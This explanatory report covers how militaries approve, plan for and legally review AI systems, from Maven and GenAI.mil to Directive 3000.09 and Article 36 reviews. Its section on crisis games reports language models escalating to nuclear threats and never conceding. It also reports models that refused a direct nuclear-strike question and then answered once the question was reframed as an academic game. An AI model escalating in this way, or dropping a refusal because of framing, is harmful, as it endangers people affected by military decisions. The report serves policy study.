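# How militaries approve and oversee the use of AI in complex operations

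## What militaries use AI for, and who decides

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, intelligence, planning and office administration. The software ranges from programs that aim a missile-defence gun to chatbots that draft memos. Before a unit may rely on any such system, a series of people have to agree: officials who pay for it, engineers who test it, lawyers who check that its use would be lawful, and commanders who judge whether it suits an operation. Others should then monitor how it performs. The arrangements differ by country. Most public documents about them come from the United States, whose Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) publishes more of its rules than most ministries do.

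### Three kinds of system

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and several other navies mount on warships as a last defence against missiles, meets this definition. In automatic mode, it searches for incoming objects, picks out those that match its threat criteria, tracks them and fires, while sailors watch and can stop it. Phalanx counts as autonomous even though it dates from around 1980 and owes little to modern machine learning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the American definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is.

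A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. A missile that an officer sends against one column is therefore semi-autonomous even if it steers itself over the last few kilometres, while a drone ordered to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds in an area is autonomous. The directive also classes weapons under human supervision as autonomous, whereas the Congressional Research Service separates them from "lethal autonomous weapon systems", which it reports are not yet in widespread development. Because these definitions differ, a writer can accurately report either that Washington has never confirmed developing autonomous weapons or that navies have operated them for decades.

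A decision-support system sorts information or recommends targets and plans, but formally leaves the decision to a person. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to have software detect, tag and track people and objects in surveillance footage so that analysts did not have to watch screens for sixteen hours. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), the system now also merges many data feeds on one map, follows targets and recommends available weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the sequence in March 2026. A user clicks on an object on the map to turn it into a "detection", which enters a workflow. The software proposes courses of action, and staff work out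 which aircraft or other asset could best strike the target. They then choose an option and send it for action within the same system. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, a rise that a Pentagon official linked to the war with Iran.

General-purpose models are large AI models, usually language models, that people can use for many tasks their makers did not specify. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models of this kind, with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model were added in August 2026 and cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Officials expected people to use ChatGPT there mainly for paperwork, such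 as travel forms, in planning, policy, logistics and administration. By September some 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about half a million used it more or less daily, according to an official quoted in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. The same official said the department would extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* had already announced deals with eight companies for that purpose. Officials said broadly that the tools on those networks would serve warfighting, intelligence and administration, but Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) called their more specific uses unclear.

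These categories describe how people use a system, so a product can move from one to another without anyone buying or installing anything new. An officer can use the same language model to tidy a supply report and to summarise intelligence about a possible target. A former senior defence official raised a similar worry about Maven in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The official argued that using the platform to command and control targeting is "fundamentally different" from using it to generate targets for people to review.

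### Four decisions

News that a military "has adopted" an AI system can refer to any of four decisions, which different people take at different times.

| Decision | What it settles | Who normally takes it |
|---|---|---|
| To buy | Whether the state pays for the system, and on what terms | Ministry officials and the programme managers of each armed service, within budgets that the legislature grants |
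| To field | Whether units may have it for operational use | Senior officials, relying on testers, lawyers and network-security staff |
| To use it in an operation | Whether it suits this mission, and within what limits | The commander responsible, with advice from planners and a military lawyer |
| To act on an output | Whether to trust and follow this alert, this proposed target, this draft | The operator, analyst or commander who receives it |

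Fielding is the decision that outsiders most often confuse with related ones. For weapons, the Department of Defense defines it as making a system available for operational use or placing it into such use, as opposed to testing it or trying it out in exercises, regardless of how the department acquired the system. The US Marine Corps made a fielding decision when it opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026, as reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Whether a commander should rely on Maven in a particular raid, and whether an analyst should believe what the screen showed, were separate decisions.

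Maven also shows how widely an organisation can spread the first three decisions. The Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $480 million with Palantir in May 2024, and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the system a formal "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget. His memo moved the contracts to an existing Army agreement. It also moved the role of authorising official, who formally accepts the security risk of running the software on military networks, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The commands that fight with Maven are separate from these offices, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) noted that all of those commands were already using it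 by then.

Events do not always follow the order in the table. Tens of thousands of people used Maven before it became a program of record. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the services had lacked formal training for Maven because it was not yet a program of record, but that the loose structure also helped it spread so fast.

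*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), by a US Navy engineering officer, explains that Army computing ranges from cloud systems at home bases to field devices with no connection. Each setting needs its own assessment, so permission to run an AI tool on the Army's main network does not carry over to the field.

The gap between the last two decisions depends on the kind of system. With Maven, a commander allows the staff to use the software, and someone later accepts or rejects a particular target, though the gap may be short. With an autonomous weapon such as Phalanx, nobody decides on each shot once the crew has switched it to automatic, although a sailor may still intervene. Whoever decides to activate the gun must therefore exercise beforehand all the judgement that a person would otherwise exercise target by target. With general-purpose models, by contrast, hardly anyone decides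 to use a chatbot in an operation, but hundreds of thousands of people act on its outputs every day, each on their own judgement.

### The chain of command and the law

Decisions about operations follow the chain of command, the line of authority along which orders pass down and reports pass up. In the United States, it runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, eleven senior officers each responsible for a region or a function such as transport or cyber operations. It then runs through subordinate commanders to units and individual operators. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments are outside this chain. They recruit, train and equip the forces that combatant commanders use, so the people who buy and field a system are seldom the people who use it in war.

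Under the Department of Defense's directive, the services must certify that operators have had suitable training, and combatant commanders must use a weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. A commander in a situation that testers did not foresee must therefore decide whether the approval still covers it, even though someone else gave that approval, perhaps years earlier and in another organisation.

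Commanders can delegate authority to subordinates. A general may let a colonel approve certain strikes, but remains answerable for delegating that authority. Two kinds of instruction accompany the delegation. Rules of engagement state when, where, against whom and on whose authority a force may shoot. The commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose for subordinates to follow when the plan no longer fits. Military lawyers, engineers and a supplier's staff can advise at any level, but they do not command. A commander may override a lawyer's objection, but takes a serious personal risk in doing so.

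The law of armed conflict binds everyone in this line. Three of its duties are relevant whenever AI is used in an attack. Their standard wording is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts versions of all three duties as binding customary law.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A person's status is not always visible. The law protects a fighter who has surrendered or lies wounded, and a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. Software that correctly recognises a rifle in an image therefore provides only part of the information needed to decide whether the person carrying it may be attacked.

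Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule can permit an attack that kills civilians and prohibit one on a genuine military target. Commanders must weigh harm against advantage, which have no common unit, based on what they could reasonably know beforehand. A program might estimate how many people are inside a building, but the value of destroying it depends on the wider campaign, and someone still has to judge what counts as "excessive".

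The duty to take precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. This duty continues after the order to attack, so it is hard to meet with a weapon that may strike an hour after a person last looked at the scene.

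The directive places all three duties on the people who authorise or direct the use of a weapon, or who operate it, and makes no separate provision for the machine. There is disagreement about whether people can meet these duties when they use an autonomous weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, partly because they doubt that such weapons can comply with distinction and proportionality. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Both positions are plausible in some settings and weak in others.

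### What makes a setting complex

When the War Department announced its agreements for classified networks, it promised better decisions in "complex operational environments" and left the phrase undefined. Four features make an operation complex in a way that matters for AI:

- Civilians and fighters occupy the same space, so that distinction and proportionality are both in play at once.
- The enemy adapts. The Pentagon's directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and other countermeasures among the causes of weapon failure, and an opponent who learns how a system recognises targets will change what it sees.
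- Information is incomplete, and more of it may not arrive before someone has to decide.
- The operation's aims conflict, or they change while it is under way.

A warship defending itself against missiles on the open sea meets few of these conditions. The missiles are small and fast, there are usually no civilians nearby, and the crew's only aim is to survive. Engineers can describe the threat in advance, and testers can fire targets at the ship's gun until they know how it behaves. The directive requires extra approval from top officials for many autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships against objects rather than people. Even at sea, conditions can change. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook an airliner for an attacking warplane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

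Suppose that soldiers plan to capture a militia leader in a city apartment block. Decision-support software correctly identifies a truck outside the building, but the image doesn't show whether it belongs to the militia or to a family on the second floor. The militia knows about the drones overhead and has sent someone across town with the leader's phone. Halfway through the planning, the commander learns that ceasefire talks have started, so a raid that looked worth some risk in the morning could now wreck the campaign's larger purpose. Even if the software was accurate at every step, the commander would still not know whether to order the raid.

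### How much outsiders can see

Secrecy limits any account of how militaries make these decisions. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that few people outside the government and its contractors know how Maven works, though both now share more than they did. When DefenseScoop reporters asked the eleven combatant commands how the change in Maven's status might affect its use, several referred them to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. Even less is public about autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the top-level approval. Human Rights Watch (2023) recorded that when members of civil society groups asked again at a briefing in January 2023, an official would not discuss individual systems.

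The information that becomes public tends to come from people with a reason to promote the technology. Officials themselves announced the user numbers for Maven and GenAI.mil at a trade conference, and a former senior defence official dismissed Stanley's public demonstration of Maven as an "extended Palantir commercial". The user numbers are probably an accurate count of people with access, but they don't show how often commanders reject what the software proposes, or how often they are right to.

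## How planners handle AI in ambiguous operations

The US armed forces plan operations involving more than one service through a seven-step sequence called the Joint Planning Process. A staff works out what the mission requires, drafts several ways of carrying it out, tries them against an imagined enemy and compares them, then writes orders for the one the commander chooses. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) has nearly the same seven steps. Britain mostly uses NATO's version because the UK Ministry of Defence adopts NATO doctrine where it can instead of writing its own.

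The AI systems that a force might use are usually in service before planning begins. Planners decide whether to use a system in the operation, within what limits, and what people will do if it fails. NATO doctrine contains little specific guidance on these decisions. Its chapter on the seven steps does not mention AI. Under an annex on future planning, information planners should consider "the degree, areas, and focus" of AI in decision-making, and cyber planners should look for vulnerabilities to data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data a system depends on. Otherwise, planners have to consider an AI tool under the same headings as any other equipment.

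### From mission to order

Planning starts when a higher headquarters sends a directive and the commander gives the staff initial guidance on timing, legal limits and coordination. NATO advises each headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time, so that subordinates have time to plan. At this point the staff should find out which AI systems the force will bring and under what conditions testers and officials have cleared them for use. These conditions cover place, time, target types, environment and supervision. A tool that needs new approval may not be ready in time.

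In mission analysis, the staff establishes what the force must achieve and what restricts it. The staff should also give any AI system a specific task at this stage. "Alert the watch officer to small boats within five miles" gives testers and operators something to check, whereas "use the recognition software" is too vague to plan around. In a coalition, the restrictions include national caveats, which are limits a country puts on the use of its own troops, so one ally's operators might be unable to use a tool that another ally relies on. American planners may also feel pressure to find AI a role. Courtney reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened in a January 2026 memo to review funding for exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. The threat does not cover real operations, but staffs form their habits in exercises.

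The staff then drafts several courses of action, or alternative ways to accomplish the mission. NATO planners test whether each one is feasible, is worth the likely losses and expense, is complete, accomplishes the mission, and differs enough from the others to give the commander a real choice. An AI system complicates the last test. Plans to enter a city from the north and from the south look different on a map, but if both depend on the same software to find ambushes, a single failure could ruin either. The staff needs to know whether each course of action would still work without the software.

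Officers then wargame each course of action in turns of action, reaction and counter-action, ideally against both the enemy's most likely plan and its most dangerous one. The officer playing the enemy should attack the AI system as well as the troops, by jamming the drone that supplies its data or hiding vehicles under tarpaulins. The others can then work out how soon operators would notice and what they would do. NATO cautions that a wargame cannot validate or invalidate a course of action. If the umpires assume that the software is right nine times in ten, the game will show the consequences of that assumption but provide no evidence that it is correct.

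After comparing the options, the staff recommends one. The commander may accept it, change it, merge it with another or ask for a new one, and should explain the decision, including which risks are acceptable. At this step an identifiable person, the commander, either agrees to rely on an AI system in the plan or removes it.

In the last step, the staff turns the decision into an order. The order needs to state the limits on the AI system in words that a tired operator can apply: what the tool is for, where and when it may run, who watches it, what its output permits people to do, and when they must stop using it. The staff also has to request rules of engagement and specify training. Any fallback described in the order needs people and equipment. For example, if a ship sails with fewer lookouts because software will monitor the sea, its crew can't simply return to using lookouts when the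 software fails.

### Assumptions, branches and intent

Planners write down an assumption when they lack a fact but cannot continue without one. Under NATO's rules, an assumption must be logical, realistic and necessary, and it must not assume away a critical problem. "The militia will not use civilian trucks" would fail this test in most cities. "The enemy's boats resemble those in the test images" might pass if someone keeps checking it during the operation. The staff treats each assumption as a possible source of risk and must plan an alternative, called a branch, if one proves false.

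A branch is an option prepared in advance for a foreseeable setback or opportunity. Planners link it to a decision point, and can set out in a table what the commander must know before choosing it. In NATO's example, the staff recommends moving a supply base if the threat of a ground attack has degraded the main base for over two weeks, the alternative is ready, local forces can guard it and the commander has the authority. Planners could write something similar for AI. For example, if analysts found three wrong labels in an hour, the watch officer would stop using the tool and the patrol would slow to the pace that human observers can support. This works only if somebody is counting the wrong labels, and it covers only the failures that the staff thought of.

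For everything else, armed forces rely on commander's intent and mission command. NATO describes mission command as "centralised intent and decentralised execution", which leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve the commander's purpose. The initial statement of intent must cover the purpose of the main activities, their broad order, their link to higher objectives, and which risks the commander accepts. Suppose it reads, "Get the civilians out without restarting the war, even if some fighters escape." A lieutenant who sees a suspicious truck leaving the area would understand that stopping it probably isn't worth a gunfight.

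Image-recognition software will keep labelling trucks by the same criteria after an operation's purpose has changed. A language model can take a statement of intent into account if somebody types it in, but a commander cannot hold the model responsible for misreading it. The intent therefore has to reach the people who can restrict the tool or switch it off. A plan can also make it easier to stop using a tool than to expand its use. Any operator might have permission to stop using it, while only a headquarters with access to lawyers and test results could extend it to a new area or type of target. This arrangement lets a lieutenant be more careful while preventing anyone from widening an approval in the middle of a fight.

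### What the risk matrix does badly

Military staffs commonly grade risks on a matrix of probability and severity. In the US Army's version, the probability of a harmful event runs from unlikely to frequent and its severity from negligible to catastrophic. Each combination has a rating of low, medium, high or extremely high, which helps determine how senior an officer must be to accept the risk. The method suits road accidents because an army has decades of records on them.

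A new AI system may have no comparable record. On the Army's matrix, a catastrophic event rates medium if it is unlikely and extremely high if it is likely. A planner who knows only that a wrong label could lead to the destruction of a bus full of people could therefore defend any rating in that range, and that rating may determine whether approval must come from a battalion commander or a general. The completed matrix doesn't show whether the planner's estimate of likelihood came from ten thousand trials or a guess.

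Plausible guesses about an AI system's error rate can differ widely. Someone who has only seen a good demonstration might call an error rate low whether it is one in 10,000 or one in 100. If the software examines 2,000 vehicles a day, wrongly labeling one in 10,000 as hostile would produce an average of one error every five days, while wrongly labeling one in 100 would produce about twenty a day.

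The matrix also treats each failure as a separate accident. Software errors often share a cause, so a tool that cannot recognise a truck under a tarpaulin may miss every covered truck on the same morning. An opponent can also cause such failures deliberately, and has more reason to do so the more the force relies on the tool, so the probability of failure depends partly on the plan itself.

During mission analysis, NATO staff record the source, cause and consequences of a risk but not its likelihood or impact, because both depend on courses of action that planners have not yet developed. Later they estimate the two, choose warning signs and consider how fast the risk might change. Engineers who follow MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, grade software by how much control it has over a hazard, and require more rigorous development and testing as that control grows. They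 do not rely on a failure probability for software, because historical data cannot supply one as it can for hardware.

A planner could write "unknown" in the probability column, then ask how bad the outcome of an error could be and whether a person would catch it in time. Limiting what the tool may do would lower the risk even if its error rate remained unknown. It would be fairer to compare the tool with whatever the force would use instead than to treat every unknown as the worst case. Assuming the worst would exclude almost any new tool, including some that make fewer mistakes than an analyst at the end of a sixteen-hour shift.

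### One recognition tool in three operations

A hypothetical tool examines drone video, draws boxes around vehicles and boats, and labels each one hostile, civilian or unknown. It cannot fire weapons. In every setting, it detects 95% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A planner might set the following limits for three operations.

| | Escorting merchant ships | Fighting in a city | Evacuating civilians |
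|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles or boats seen in a day | 50, of which 5 are hostile | 2,000, of which 10 are hostile | 5,000, of which 1 is hostile |
| Share of "hostile" labels that are right | 84% | 19% | About 1% |
| Task | Alert the watch officer to approaching boats | Suggest where analysts should look | Find blocked roads and stranded vehicles |
| What its output permits | Turning a camera on the boat and hailing it | Further checks; analysts need other evidence before proposing a target | Sending a traffic team; operators turn off the "hostile" label |
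| When to stop using it | In fog, or if the enemy starts using fishing boats | In heavy smoke, or after three wrong labels in a sample of 50 | If ground teams find people on roads that it showed as empty |
| Fallback | Radar and lookouts who are already on duty | Analysts watch fewer streets and the advance slows | Checkpoints, spotters and radio reports |

The percentages differ because harmless vehicles far outnumber hostile ones in the city and on the evacuation route. In the evacuation, the tool would flag about 100 harmless vehicles for the one hostile vehicle it might find, so a soldier who treated each alert as a threat would nearly always be pointing a weapon at harmless people.

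At sea, the most serious mistake is to miss an attacking boat, so the planner can accept many false alarms as long as an alert leads only to a closer look. The planner must also make sure that nobody treats the label "civilian" as proof that a boat is harmless. In the city, the planner worries more about a wrong "hostile" label, because people might die if nobody checked it before a strike. Working without the software is also harder there. If it was monitoring twelve streets and the analysts can manage only four, the commander needs a smaller or slower operation.

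In the evacuation, the staff's main aim is to leave nobody behind, so a useful tool would have to do an entirely different job. A car with mattresses on the roof may also look unlike anything in the test images. The military might still want warning of an attack on the convoy, but a tool whose alerts are wrong 99% of the time is a poor way to get it.

These figures depend on how many hostile vehicles are present, which the staff has to estimate. If the city contained 100 hostile vehicles instead of 10, about 71% of the "hostile" labels would be right. The example also assumes that the tool performs equally well everywhere, and testers may find that it doesn't. Courtney says an assurance case, a structured argument backed by test evidence, applies to a specific range of operational contexts. If the tool's assurance case covers only open water, the planner should leave the tool out of the city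 plan or ask for more tests.

### AI that drafts courses of action

In a series of human-machine teaming experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints (DASH), the US Air Force has been testing whether software can produce plans. The second experiment took place at an unclassified site of the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis in downtown Las Vegas (Henley, 2025). A team working on the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System led it, with partners that included a research unit specialising in human performance.

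In one exercise, teams with and without software competed at matching weapons to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports Major General Robert Claude as saying that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software was about 400 times faster, which matches Claude's numbers if it refers to time per option (0.8 seconds for the software and 320 seconds for people). Claude also said that some of the software's plans would not have worked, and that people would have to check them "for the foreseeable future".

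The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives a more favourable account, in which the software was about as accurate as people after two weeks of development. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No staff could properly check 300 options at that speed, and options beyond the number people can check don't help a commander. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force calculated that a single adjustment would have raised the figure above 90%. At 70%, staff would have to find about 90 faulty options in every 300 or trust the software to rank them.

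For the third experiment, in autumn 2025, the Air Force brought together planners from the United States, Canada and Britain and tools from six developers, according to Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026). They planned airstrikes, rerouted aircraft after damage to a base, investigated unusual signals and defended a disabled warship. The results favoured the software more clearly. In the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund said the software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best systems were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

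These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one describes the best of the machines and the other describes human performance in general. Ohlund also cautioned, in an interview with Breaking Defense (2026), that the Air Force had made the scenario complex and unfamiliar to stretch the human planners. People working on problems they had trained for might do better. His team saw no hallucinations (false output presented as fact), although planning algorithms had made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests.

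The experiment is good evidence that software can quickly combine fuel, timing, routes and the make-up of a force into a workable plan. Engineers can state those constraints in numbers, but the commander outside the apartment block has to judge whether a raid would wreck the ceasefire talks. A high score for tactical validity is weak evidence of how well software would handle that question.

Thunderforge, another American project, is meant for that wider level of planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would be the first users, and that the system would combine Scale's software with Anduril's Lattice platform and Microsoft's language models. Defense One (2025) listed its intended tasks as including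 developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and making strategic assessments. According to the contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) would simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. The announcement contains no evidence of how well the system plans.

According to NATO's doctrine, the real value of wargames is that they let the commander and staff visualise the operation and gain insight into the enemy. Officers who are given the winning plan from a thousand automated games miss that practice, and may be slower to see when events depart from the plan. If similar models play both sides, they may also tune the plan to defeat an enemy who acts as the models do. But the software might alert a staff with time for only one game to a dangerous enemy move that nobody had considered. It would probably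 help most if officers used it to find such moves and then played them out themselves.

### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have also put general-purpose language models in charge of imaginary countries in simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) scored the models' choices on a scale where 450 meant tactical nuclear use and 1,000 meant strategic nuclear war. All of the models made nuclear threats. They crossed the tactical threshold less often than they threatened to, though many were willing to cross it, and strategic war was rare. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but it had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and the simulation's random accidents raised both to 1,000. Anthropic's Claude never went above 850.

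How the models behaved when losing may matter more to planners than their nuclear threats. No model ever chose a concession, even a symbolic one. The study suggests that the models may have learned escalation more easily than concession during training, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A staff that asked such a model for five courses of action might receive five ways to press on, even when a withdrawal or pause would serve the commander's purpose better.

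Playing a national leader in a game is a different task from drafting options for a staff, and a planner can ask a model for an option that involves withdrawing. But the framing of a request affects what models will do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse in a planning cell, where the written material for exercises and real operations can look much alike.

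In that game, the countries Alpha and Beta compete for an invented resource by choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and it wins if it launches. These rules make the game a poor guide to how a model would behave in a real crisis, because they reward a first strike and leave Beta unable to retaliate. They matter less to the study's main question, whether the language of the prompt changes the decision. The researchers kept everything else the same up to the tenth round, so any difference there must come from the language. The question is a practical one for NATO, which has two official languages and 32 members.

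*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Shrivastava and colleagues that measured how inconsistently models respond to military crises in open-ended answers. A planning staff can run a simple version of that check by giving a model the same problem several times, in different words and in more than one language. If the recommendations change, they depended on the wording. The staff still has to test the plan if the recommendations stay the same, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every wording and language.

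## Legal and policy review of weapons before fielding

A planning staff can choose only among weapons that its government has already cleared. Military lawyers check whether the force could use a new weapon lawfully. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons. These reviews often end years before anyone knows where the force will fight, so the reviewers have to judge a weapon by the uses they expect.

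### The legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers buyers as well as makers, so a country that imports a missile cannot simply rely on the exporter's review. Each state decides how to conduct its reviews, including who carries them out, what evidence they need and whether to share the results outside the ministry. No international body checks that reviews take place, and only a minority of the treaty's more than 170 parties are publicly known to have a review procedure. The United States is not a party, but the Pentagon has required similar reviews as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

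Reviewers normally work from a file containing a technical description of the weapon, its intended targets and settings, the draft instructions for operators, and test results on accuracy and reliability. If the weapon injures people in a new way, they also need medical evidence. They then answer a few questions. Does a treaty ban this type of weapon outright, as one bans lasers designed to blind? Would it cause suffering that serves no military purpose? Can a force aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects? Would it do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

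The lawyers may reject the weapon, ask for more evidence, clear it, or clear it with limits, such as use only against vehicles, or only at sea with an operator watching. For an autonomous weapon, these limits are probably the most useful part of the review, because planners can copy them into an order.

A favourable review doesn't make every later use lawful. A rifle passes review even though a soldier could murder a prisoner with it. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, a state has to assess a weapon in its normal or expected use, and need not foresee every way someone might misuse it.

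### Software and "expected use"

A rifle's expected use is fairly easy to describe. It works in much the same way in Norway as in Mali, and the soldier who fires it decides whom to shoot. The reviewer mainly has to establish that a soldier can aim it. An autonomous weapon partly takes over the task of distinguishing military targets from everything else, so the reviewer has to assess how well it does that. The result is an error rate, and no treaty states what error rate is acceptable.

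Suppose a ministry wants a munition that circles over an area and dives on any vehicle it finds carrying an air-defence radar. In desert trials it almost never struck anything else. If the lawyers take "expected use" to mean deserts, they have good evidence for their approval, but it doesn't cover a commander fighting near a town. If they take it to mean anywhere the army might fight, they are approving behaviour nobody has observed, such as the munition's reaction to a lorry with a satellite dish on its roof. Reading the treaty more closely won't resolve this, so they need engineers to tell them which differences between settings affect the software, and the engineers may not know.

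Updates also complicate review, because the developer might retrain the munition's software every month as the enemy changes its camouflage. If lawyers reviewed every version as a new weapon, units would fight with old software while they waited, but without any further review the weapon would soon behave differently from the one the lawyers approved. A ministry could decide beforehand which changes require a new review, such as a new type of target, and have engineers confirm that smaller updates perform at least as well as the approved version. That would not work for software that keeps learning after release, because there would be no fixed version to test.

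Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs a review. It fires nothing, but a tool that influences every strike could count as part of a "method of warfare". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes the related argument that Pentagon policy should treat the chain of software between finding a target and striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

### Australia and China

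Australia has published more about its reviews than most countries. It described its Article 36 process in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and a 2019 paper placed the review within a wider "system of control". The system runs from a weapon's design through testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures to an assessment after operations. This makes it easier for lawyers to judge a weapon by its expected use, because they can count on later controls to keep it in the settings they considered. But their approval then depends on those controls. Australia doesn't normally publish its reviews, so outsiders can examine the procedure but not how strictly Australia applies it.

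China has joined the protocol too. In a 2021 position paper, it told other governments that countries need to ensure new weapons comply with humanitarian law. In 2022 it listed features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, including no human control throughout a mission, no means of stopping the weapon once it has started, and an ability to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all of the listed features to count as unacceptable. If so, a developer could avoid the category by adding a way to stop the weapon.

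China has not published a comparable account of who reviews its weapons, what evidence they receive or what they have rejected. Its procedure may be thorough, but other governments would have to take that on trust. Australian officials have described the steps they follow, so allies and critics can at least ask whether they followed them.

### Directive 3000.09 as a procedure

The United States conducts a policy review in addition to the legal one. The latest public version of its rules, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that apply non-lethal force.

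An office developing a weapon must first establish whether the directive applies. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers all the way to the target, and systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. Maven recommends targets but carries no weapon, so it appears to fall outside the directive.

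If the directive applies, the office must find out whether the weapon needs senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons don't, provided that nobody intends them to operate in an autonomous mode. The directive also exempts three groups of autonomous weapons:

- supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, from sudden or massed attack by striking equipment
- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels by striking equipment
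- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Equipment can have people inside it, so an attacking aircraft with a pilot would presumably count as equipment. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The Pentagon's purchasing rules must also require officials to record why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding.

All other autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins roughly when engineers have a preliminary design and the programme commits to building it. Laboratory research and early field experiments come earlier and need no senior approval, as Horowitz told Breaking Defense.

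| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it in practice |
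| Control of engagements | The weapon keeps to the time and area that the commander intends, or else stops or asks for instructions | Trained operators can understand its status and switch its functions on and off |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences, and accounts for risks to non-targets | Safety and security measures are in place, along with monitoring for changes in setting, data and use |
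| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At both stages, the officials must also check whether a weapon that uses AI is consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. All three must approve each time, so any one of them can block a weapon.

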